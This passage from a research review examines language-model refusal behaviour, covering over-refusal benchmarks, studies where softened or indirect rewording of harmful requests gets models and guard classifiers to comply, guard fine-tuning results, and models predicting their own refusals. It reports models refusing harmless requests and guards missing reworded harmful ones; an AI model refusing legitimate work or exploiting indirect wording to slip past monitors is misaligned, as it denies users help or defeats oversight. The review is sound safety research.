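Both findings can be right, because a trade-off within one model needn't appear across models. Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. But models can also differ in how far apart they score the two groups.

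The next table gives an invented example in which the scores of harmless lookalikes and harmful requests follow two bell curves with the same spread. Separation is the distance between the two averages, and the threshold is measured from the harmless average. Both are in standard deviations.

| Model | Separation | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict setting | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
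| A, lenient setting | 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.6% |

Moving model A's threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Model B barely separates the two groups, so it makes both errors more often than model C, which separates them well. If models resembled A and differed only in their thresholds, over-refusal and harmful compliance would have a strong negative correlation. Adding models like B and C weakens that correlation and can reverse it. In the earlier worked example, changing the ratio of refused to answered cases moved the threshold, while adding balanced cases improved the separation.

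System prompts can shift the refusal threshold in real models. When Cui and colleagues told four models to be helpful and safe, all four refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 55 points more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful requests and only 10 points more of the harmless ones.

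The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and used the hard subset of their harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful compliance only when the reply itself was harmful, so a model could answer a harmful request innocuously without penalty. Their margins of error suggest that they used all 80,000 harmless requests, which are easier on average.

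The correlation of −0.03 depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38, a modest trade-off that could still be due to chance with so few models. The published rates also cover 22 models, not 21, and the lowest over-refusal rate among them is 0.04%, for Mistral 7B.

Harmful compliance was also hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every reply. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. By the standard formula, scores this unreliable would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.6. One of the researchers inspected 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those counts should total no more than 50, so the account of this check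 must contain a mistake.

The audit is therefore weak evidence that the two errors are unrelated, but good evidence that a model can keep one rare without making the other common. Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of the harmless requests and gave no harmful replies to the harmful ones. Even a strong trade-off would be little evidence for prototypes, because any harm score with a threshold produces one, whether the score is based on similarity to a prototype, similarity to stored exemplars or a list of words.

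In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 9% of all harmless prompts in the dataset. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a message from someone proud to be Jewish. The name of a group often targeted by hate speech seems to act as a surface cue. Al Hasan and Biswas also found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people, and suggest that safety data concentrates on the most prominent targets. That would fit a prototype of hate speech built around its best-known victims, but they couldn't inspect the training data. Prompts about Jewish people also produced one of Llama 3.1 8B's highest rates of harmful compliance, although it was only 0.19%, so the model doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

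### What recent models still refuse

In August 2026, as groundwork for another experiment, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites to six commercial models. Two models from other companies judged each reply, and Jordan counted a refusal only when both judges agreed. These are the refusal rates for prompts that the suites label as harmless:

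| Test suite | Prompts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OKTest | 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| EvoRefuse | 582 | 2.2% | 11.9% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
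| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |

XSTest is close to saturated, so it can hardly distinguish these models any more. The worst result, GPT-5 mini's 2.8%, is seven questions out of 250, whereas Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 95. For questions of this kind, developers have largely fixed the strong reaction to violent verbs that models had in 2023. FalseReject still produces many refusals, even from the two models with the lowest rates.

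The table leaves out requests that a provider's separate classifier blocked. On OR-Bench's hard subset, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen came from the classifier. On FalseReject, the classifier blocked 13.0%. A deployed system can therefore keep over-refusing after the main model has mostly stopped. *RefusalBench* counts blocked requests as refusals, so its method would give Opus 5 a much higher rate than the table does.

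Counting refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply can also mislead. Across all the prompts, this method gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 20.9% and 11.5% from the judges. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse more conversationally.

Most of the refused prompts asked for something usable. Two models labelled each prompt by what a full answer would provide. Where the labels agreed, 91.7% of the prompts called for a procedure, script, template or analysis of weaknesses, and the rest for an explanation or opinion. Jordan's labels cover only refused prompts, so we can't tell from them whether asking for something usable makes a refusal more likely. But many XSTest questions ask only for a fact or a definition, which may partly explain why current models handle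 them well.

These refusals look less like reactions to single words than Llama 2's did. A harmless request for a procedure can resemble a typical harmful request in both its vocabulary and what it asks for, so the refusals are consistent with a prototype based on meaning. They are equally consistent with a rule, since a model that sometimes misapplied a policy against detailed instructions would refuse the same requests.

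Models also refused more often when the harm was debatable. PHTest has a separate group of 1,149 prompts that its creators consider controversial. All six models refused these roughly two to four times as often as PHTest's harmless prompts. Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of the controversial prompts and 5.7% of the harmless ones.

Jordan tested whether the refusals were stable by giving the refused prompts, except those from the harmful suites, to the same models four more times. Few prompts got both refusals and answers, from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend on how Jordan treats replies on which the judges disagreed. Under the most permissive rule, the share was between 22% and 35% for every model. The measure also misses any prompt that a model refused at first and then answered all four times.

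If most refusals are as stable as Jordan concludes, that counts against one version of the noisy-rule account, in which a model has learned the rule but applies it unreliably from one attempt to the next. The account could still fit a model that misread the same request in the same way every time. Röttger and colleagues found that very small changes to a question or a system prompt could sometimes turn a refusal into an answer. Stable replies to identical wording, together with sensitivity to small edits, would suggest that something in the wording triggers the refusals, though the two findings come from models three years apart.

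### How selection shapes the results

These percentages don't estimate how often a model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their hard subset exaggerates the problem. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of that subset but 73% of the full dataset, which itself consists of requests written to provoke refusals.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. A model whose refusals helped choose the hard subset is bound to do badly on it. A later model might make as many mistakes on other requests and still look better on this subset. This may explain part of the improvement in newer models, but probably not all of it, since versions within a family mostly ranked in the same order on the full dataset.

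Using OR-Bench as evidence for the prototype hypothesis is circular. The dataset started from requests that Mixtral produced when asked what language models would reject, and these were probably typical harms. Mixtral then rewrote them as harmless requests that stayed close to the originals, and the hard subset kept the ones that models refused. We would therefore expect the refused requests to resemble typical harms even if the hypothesis were false. A test of the hypothesis also needs harmless requests that resemble unusual harms, and this procedure is unlikely to produce many.

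Researchers could use OR-Bench to test whether, among requests with equally alarming wording, models are more likely to refuse those that more closely resemble a typical harm. People could rate the resemblance without knowing which requests models refused. The full dataset would be more useful for this test than the hard subset because it includes requests that models answered.

Disputed labels make the results harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues compared their panel of voting models with human experts and found that the panel approved 16% of the harmful requests. Assuming that up to a tenth of the rewritten requests were harmful, they estimate that about 1.8% of the approved ones are. In a dataset of 80,000, that could be as many as 1,440, more than the whole hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so selecting requests that models refused would tend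 to collect these mistakes. If only a fifth of the 1,440 ended up in the hard subset, they would make up about a fifth of it, and models would be right to refuse them.

The labels also depend on which models vote. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus off the panel because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. It refused 91% of the hard subset. Those refusals may well be mistakes, but the benchmark defines harmlessness by the votes of less cautious models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the panel and still refused 88% of the subset. It may have labeled many of these requests harmless and refused them anyway, or the other two models may have outvoted it.

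FalseReject's human annotators kept requests that looked sensitive but that a model could answer safely with enough context. Zhang and colleagues point out that many such requests have both a safe and an unsafe reading. A model that refuses one may be giving too much weight to the unsafe reading, which is a different mistake from confusing a question about killing a frozen program with one about killing a person. Some developers may want that caution. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might accept GPT-4's refusals about fictional characters' private details as a trade-off for protecting real people's.

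## Harmful requests that do not look typical

The prototype hypothesis also predicts that models will answer harmful requests that don't resemble typical harms. Ordinary collections of harmful requests don't test this well because the requests differ in subject, severity and wording at once. Karne's test avoids this by varying only explicitness.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

The 647 requests came from three public test sets. Each had a blunt version that stated the harmful aim outright, a direct version that stated it plainly, and an indirect version that only implied it. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing and scored how explicit each one was from 1 to 10. The blunt versions averaged 9.1, the direct versions 6.2, and the indirect versions 3.3.

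Two people separately checked 100 sets of blunt, direct and indirect versions. They judged that the aim had stayed the same in 97% and 100% of the sets, and identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the difference between those two is less certain. The study also leaves out some of the most sensitive requests. Karne dropped 67 requests, including 29, mostly about biology, that the language model preparing the versions had refused to handle.

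For every version, Karne collected eight replies from Gemma-4-31B, Google's open-weight model, and later from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help.

| Version | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) | 27 (4.2%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) | 114 (17.6%) |
| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) | 482 (74.5%) |

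A user who asked only once would get harmful help less often than this, but the gradient is still very steep, and it appeared in all three test sets. Length alone can't explain the gradient. The indirect versions were the longest, but Gemma answered the blunt versions less often than the direct ones, even though the blunt versions were longer.

Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were softened. Answering might have been reasonable if the softened versions asked for something milder. To test this, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests instead of the softened ones. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders found at least one answer harmful. Two annotators also read 200 of the answers beside the original requests and judged whether each gave the user what they had asked for in a usable form. One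 said yes for all 198 answers they rated, and the other for 194 of 200.

The harmful aim may still have been harder to recognize in the indirect versions. Karne's annotators saw all three versions side by side, so the blunt one would have given away the aim of the others. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) used a similar scale for instructions to robots, but its annotators didn't know where on the scale each instruction fell. They saw harmful intent in all of the bluntest instructions, 82% of the most indirect ones and 10% of harmless controls. People therefore also miss some harm in indirect wording, but far less than Gemma, which declined 98% of the blunt requests and only 47% of the indirect ones. The two studies used different requests, so this comparison is rough.

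Karne checked whether Gemma had recognized the harm and answered anyway, using the model's harm reading, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. Across the 344 requests, the reading averaged 3.8 lower for the softer version that Gemma answered than for the blunt version. Refused requests averaged 3.1 at the indirect level and 4.9 at the blunt level, while answered requests averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level. These results are evidence against the idea that the model represents the harm well but doesn't use that knowledge. They aren't conclusive, because a single score can miss knowledge that the model holds in another form.

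### Guard models with the same blind spot

Karne set the threshold of each of four guard models to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts, then ran the same requests through all four. The last column of the table counts how many of the 344 requests had a version that got past the guard and that Gemma answered.

| Guard model | Flagged when blunt | Flagged when direct | Flagged when indirect | Missed, out of 344 |
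|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 153 |

The guards tended to miss the same requests that Gemma answered. At the indirect level, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and only 4% of those Gemma answered. Combining guards hardly helped. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor did, keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 1%. The best such pair still missed 163 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Monitors that used Gemma's hidden states did no better, missing between 259 and 270.

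*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found a similar overlap in three other models. Each model answered between 366 and 568 reworded harmful requests that had passed both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard, which reads hidden states.

Since guard models only classify requests, these shared errors suggest that the guards and the chat models learned to recognize harm in similar ways. A shared prototype would explain this, but the models could also be relying on the same surface cues.

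The guard gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, varied least with wording. Its flag rate differed by 17 percentage points between blunt and indirect requests, compared with 45 to 79 points for the others. We would expect this if applying a rule makes a model less dependent on resemblance. But the difference was smaller partly because the guard missed nearly a quarter of the blunt requests, which the other guards almost always caught. It also has 120 billion parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority of three runs. The written policy may well have helped, but we can't isolate its effect from this comparison.

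Karne then tested whether bluntness itself affects a guard's verdict by altering Qwen3Guard's hidden states without changing the text. Karne calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests, then added it to the hidden states for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. The guard flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

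In another version of the test, Karne calculated the difference from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless prompts. Adding that difference raised the share of these harmful requests that the guard flagged to 96%. The guard was right to flag them, but a shift learned entirely from harmless text was enough to make it do so. This is strong evidence for the cue account in this guard, although bluntness is a broader cue than a single alarming word. The evidence comes from only one guard and one kind of intervention.

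### Training a guard with indirect wording under both labels

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197. Based on the earlier worked example with two features, the guard should learn to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm if it appears only in harmful training examples, and as a sign of harmlessness if it appears only in harmless ones. If it appears equally often in both, the guard should learn to ignore it. The table gives the results, again with 1% of ordinary prompts flagged.

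| Training data | Caught: indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered | False alarms: indirect harmless prompts | False alarms: harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench | 4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
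| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

The one-sided training sets produced opposite mistakes. A guard trained with indirect wording only in harmful examples caught 98% of the indirect harmful requests, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. It flagged less than 1% of the same prompts in their original wording, so it had learned to treat indirectness as unsafe. Karne describes OR-Bench's harmless lookalikes as indirect and close to harmful subjects. A guard trained with this style mostly labeled "safe" caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests, far fewer than before any training.

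When the training data included both kinds of wording under both labels, the guard caught 89% and rarely flagged indirect harmless prompts. Across 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources, the average share it caught rose from 44% to 55%. When Karne added the OR-Bench lookalikes to this balanced training data, that average fell back to 44%. Developers often train on harmless lookalikes to reduce over-refusal, but doing so without matching harmful examples may make models comply with more harmful requests.

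These results closely match the worked example, including the direction of each error. They show that a few examples can change what a guard treats as harmful, but like the worked example, they don't establish that a prototype is involved. After balanced training, the gap in the guard's internal harm reading between the indirect requests that Gemma had refused and those it had answered fell from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations, although many of these requests had been in the training data.

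Balanced training made the guard more likely to flag harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that it flagged rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Karne attributes the problem to the harmless training examples, which contained no such words, so the words appeared only under the "unsafe" label. Training on the harmful requests in their original wording raised the rate even more, so the indirect wording wasn't the cause.

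Karne therefore added harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels of explicitness, and a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text. False alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests. But it caught only 23% of persuasively worded requests from other sources, instead of 36%. A separate attempt used only requests with alarming words as harmless examples. This nearly eliminated the false alarms on XSTest, but the guard gave very high harm scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. Keeping false alarms on ordinary prompts at 1% required such a strict threshold that the guard caught only 40% of the indirect harmful requests.

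The same pattern was stronger in Llama Guard 3. With balanced training, it caught about 90% of indirect harmful requests, up from 5%, but its false alarm rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 30%. Adding the penalty and the harmless requests with alarming words lowered that rate to 13%.

### Kinds of harm that models refuse less

Models also refuse some kinds of harm much more often than others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models with ten requests on each of 44 topics. On average, the models answered only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most were willing to give legal advice. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on 314 risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. The models refused requests involving hate speech most consistently. They were least likely to refuse requests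 involving political persuasion, automated decisions about people, and advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law.

Newer models show a similar range. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes, 92% about sex-related crimes and 91% about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. There were only 10 to 25 requests of each kind.

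*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to the 2024 benchmark, scored a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive reply as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1 only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The table therefore gives the average for the other twelve models, as well as the highest and lowest scorers among them.

| Kind of request | Average of 12 models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral Large |
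|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing division | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Violent acts | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Hate speech | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Suicide and self-injury | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Weapons | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Fraud | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Political persuasion | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Advice in regulated fields | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Automated decisions about people | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

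Small differences between rows may not mean much. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes the 2024 benchmark for reporting refusal rates without margins of error, and the newer scores don't have them either.

The kinds of harmful request that models refuse least seem atypical. One of the 2024 prompts on automated decisions asks a bank's assistant whether a client with a good credit score should get a loan. Nobody in it intends to hurt anyone, so it is far from Schein and Gray's template of a deliberate injury to a vulnerable victim. But typicality fits the rest of the ranking less well. Models refused requests about sowing division more often than requests about violent acts, although violence is surely the more typical harm. Within hate speech, Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused requests targeting people for their age, but many often complied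 when the target was gender, which is not an unusual target.

The amount of training data on each topic doesn't explain the order well either. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier safety datasets contained more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. If developers' training data has the same imbalance, models should be better at refusing requests about fraud, but they scored 0.43 on fraud and 0.69 on self-harm.

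Severity explains some of the differences. Within self-harm, the 2024 models refused requests about suicide more often than requests about cutting. Bad advice may also do less damage than a weapon. But severity can't explain why models refused requests to sow division more reliably than requests for help with violence. Li and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about indiscriminate weapons, which are severe and typical. That figure may make the system look less safe than it is, because it leaves out requests that the provider's filter blocked.

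The developer's permission best explains some of the low refusal rates. Earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o answered most of them. Xie and colleagues connect this change to OpenAI's published rules of May 2024, which allow discussion of adult topics but not erotica on request. GPT-4o still refused every request for sexually explicit content. It separated the two topics as the rules required, although requests about them probably share much of their vocabulary.

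A similar example about military requests is weaker. Zeng and colleagues link low refusal rates in newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's removal of military uses from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. But one of those versions came out in November 2023, before the change. The average refusal rate across all kinds of requests listed in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the drop wasn't specific to military subjects.

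In a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields, although Anthropic's own usage policy listed the category. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark treats the model as the whole system, whereas a real service might have a professional review the advice. A policy can restrict how customers use a model without requiring the model to refuse, so the low refusal rate isn't necessarily a mistake.

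Models also differ in which requests they refuse. Kasliwal and colleagues tested two unmodified Gemma models on the health requests from Xie and colleagues' benchmark, and one refused 10% while the other refused 90%. On the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% and Amazon's Nova Pro refused less than 1%. Nova Pro refused 87% when the prompts were framed differently, so its low rate wasn't simply a failure to recognize the subject. In 41 of the 44 topics that Xie and colleagues tested, at least one model refused all ten requests. If every model had learned the same prototype of harm from human writing, we would expect their refusals to be more similar.

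### Whether explicitness can stand in for typicality

The main objection to using Karne's study as evidence for prototypes is that it measured explicitness, whereas the hypothesis is about typicality.

Indirectness and atypicality are probably related in the harmful requests that researchers collect. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, while 298 were direct and 335 were blunt. If safety training data is similar, indirect requests are unusual examples of harmful ones, and a model that relied on typicality would have trouble with them. But we don't know how often the training data for Gemma or the guards included indirect requests.

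The harm reading offers a more direct link because, like Latent Guard, it compares requests with average harmful and harmless prompts. Softer versions moved away from the harmful average, as the prototype account predicts. The reading also predicted refusal among requests at the same level of explicitness. Among direct requests, for example, the 71 that Gemma answered had an average reading of 1.5, compared with 3.9 for the 576 it refused. The answered and refused requests therefore differ in something besides their level of explicitness, which could be typicality.

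It could also be severity, or small differences in wording within a level. The reading is also not a clean measure of typicality, because bluntness affects it. When Karne added the difference between blunt and indirect harmless prompts to Qwen3Guard's hidden states, the guard's own harm reading rose by 3.8 standard deviations. A request can therefore look closer to the average harmful prompt just because its wording is blunter.

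Gemma answered 52% of indirectly worded requests about violence and weapons, 69% of those about fraud and other non-violent crime, and 37% of those about sexual content. Violence is one of the most typical kinds of harm, so these results suggest that a typical subject gives limited protection against indirect wording. A prototype could explain this only if it consisted largely of how people phrase harmful requests, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a set of surface cues. Other tests have often found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the phrasing is unfamiliar or the language is less widely used, although Xie and colleagues found that the effect varied between models and sometimes reversed.

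None of these studies asked people to rate how typical the harms were. Karne has released the requests and a record of which ones Gemma answered, so researchers could add those ratings. They could then check whether, among direct requests of similar severity, the ones Gemma answered describe less typical harms than the ones it refused.

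## Borderline requests and graded judgements

If a model treats harm as a graded category, its refusal rate might rise gradually as requests come closer to typical harm. If it applies a firm rule, the rate should jump from almost zero to almost 100% at some point. These patterns can be hard to tell apart because a refusal rate is an average over replies, requests or models, and averaging can make a sudden jump look gradual.

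### How firm decisions produce smooth curves

Suppose we could give every request a harm score from 0 to 100. Five models each refuse any request that scores above a fixed cut-off, and their cut-offs are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Although each model's rule is all-or-nothing, the share of models that refuse rises steadily with the score, as the second column of the table shows.

A single model with one firm cut-off can produce a curve too, because language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its calculated probability. Given the same request twice, a model may begin its reply differently or, if it reasons first, reach a different conclusion about what the user wants. The model in the third column refuses any request whose score it estimates to be above 50, but its estimates vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 10. The model in the fourth column has no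 cut-off, and its probability of refusing rises smoothly with the score s, as 1 / [1 + exp(−(s − 50)/6)].

| Harm score | Five firm models, averaged | One firm model, variable reading | One graded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 35 | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| 45 | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| 55 | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| 65 | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| 75 | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Sampling each model repeatedly would reveal the first case, since each of the five models always refuses a given request or never does. The last two columns differ by at most one percentage point, so refusal rates alone could hardly distinguish those models. A researcher could instead keep a model's reasoning up to the point where it states what the user wants, then generate the rest of the reply many times. If the model follows a firm rule, the replies that follow a given interpretation should all refuse or all comply.

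Sharp results can mislead as well. If a researcher turns off random sampling, so that the model always picks the most probable token, even the graded model will give one fixed reply to each request and seem to have a cut-off. Otherwise, sharp switching would be evidence against graded responses, but not against a prototype. In Hampton's account, similarity to a prototype is a matter of degree but the answer depends on a threshold, so a prototype can also lead to a firm decision.

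### Models that predict their own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came in an original wording and two paraphrases. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

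The paper groups accuracy by how often a model actually refused a request across its wordings:

| Share of wordings refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

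Accuracy was lowest where behaviour was mixed, but much of that drop is expected when a model makes the same prediction for every wording of a request. If it refuses one wording out of three, it can be right about two at most, or 67%. GPT-5.2 scored about 67%, and the two Claude models did better, so they could partly predict which wording would change their reply.

Gondil also reports a measure of how well each model could tell its future refusals from its future answers:

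d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal, and z converts each rate into standard deviations. Overall, d′ ranged from 2.4 to 3.5, which is good. The paper uses an unsound comparison to report that d′ fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary, for example from 1.78 to 0.51 for GPT-5.2. With three wordings, a refusal rate below 20% can only be zero, so the first band contains no refusals to predict. The paper's correction for empty counts then sets the hit rate at 50%, and GPT-5.2's 3.6% error rate in that band alone produces a d′ of about 1.8.

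Sonnet 4's errors were most frequent at level 4 ("likely harmful"), where it was wrong about 20.7% of requests, compared with 9.0% of the borderline requests at level 3. These figures imply that 58 of its 63 errors were at those two levels. The paper gives refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4, without naming the model. The requests that the researcher considered borderline were therefore not borderline for the model, whose behaviour was most divided at level 4, where its errors were also most frequent. Nobody measured how far apart the levels are, so the jump in refusal rates may not be as sharp as it looks.

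When Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted its own behavior, it almost always predicted a refusal and then did not refuse. It may have recognized these requests as somewhat harmful but underestimated how harmful a request had to be before it would refuse. GPT-5.2 made both kinds of error, sometimes predicting a refusal that did not happen and sometimes refusing when it had predicted it would not.

The paper doesn't break confidence down by harm level. Overall, Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence level to 85% of its predictions and was right about 98.3% of those, whereas Llama was right about only 76.3% of its most confident predictions. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level.

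Gondil tested each request in three wordings, which can only give refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Almost no request could therefore have a rate between 40% and 60%, yet Gondil concludes that models mostly either comply or refuse, with fairly sharp transitions, because at most one request per model fell in that range. GPT-5.2 gave mixed responses to 75 of the 300 requests, and the Claude models to between 32 and 38. Since each wording got only one reply, we can't tell whether the paraphrase or chance made the difference.

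The yes-or-no count also hides gradation within replies, because the main analysis treats a partial refusal as a refusal. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%. Many of its replies evidently declined one part of a request and helped with another, so the content of a model's replies can change gradually even if the shift to refusing is abrupt.

### Requests that a model refuses only some of the time

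Many answers to the same wording give a much better measure. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) collected 40 answers per wording from each of nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. With 40 answers, the standard error for a true rate of 50% is about 8 percentage points, so a researcher can easily distinguish a model whose answers are split from one that nearly always responds the same way. In their method, dynamic boundary evaluation, they look for requests that a particular model handles correctly about half the time. A model passes by withholding harmful help or, in a separate test of over-refusal, by answering a harmless request.

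The team first wrote 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests of widely varying difficulty. For 293 of the harmful requests and 299 of the harmless ones, at least one of the nine models passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Divided responses are therefore common in a set built to include difficult cases. They were much less common in Jordan's repeated trials with commercial models, though those trials used far fewer attempts per prompt.

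Far fewer requests divided the models as a group. The average pass rate across all nine was between 40% and 60% for only 40 of the harmful requests and 64 of the harmless ones. This average can also mislead, because if eight models always pass and one never does, it is 89%, which looks like slight uncertainty although no model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues therefore selected requests by the pass rates of individual models.

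To compare models, they used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(pass) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))]

The difficulty of requests near the boundary varied widely between models. For harmful requests, the average ranged from −2.21 for one model to 0.67 for another. According to the formula, a model that passed half the time at the higher difficulty would pass about 95% of the time at the lower one, so a request that is borderline for one model can be easy for another.

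This formula assumes a smooth curve, so the curve can't be evidence that refusal changes gradually. For requests near a model's own boundary, the predicted pass rates were typically off by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of request. Sampling alone would produce an error of about 8 points. If every model ranked requests on the same scale of harm, one difficulty score per request should predict their behaviour better than that. The misfit is mild evidence against a prototype that all models share, although a curve of the wrong steepness could also cause some of it.

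These results rule out the simplest version of a firm rule, in which a model makes the same decision about a request every time. A model could still be applying a firm rule but interpreting the same request differently at different times.

### Disagreement among human raters

People also disagree about borderline harm, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about bookends. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations in which other people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

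An expert's label differed from the majority's in 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so some of this gap may reflect their knowledge of the policy rather than a different idea of harm.

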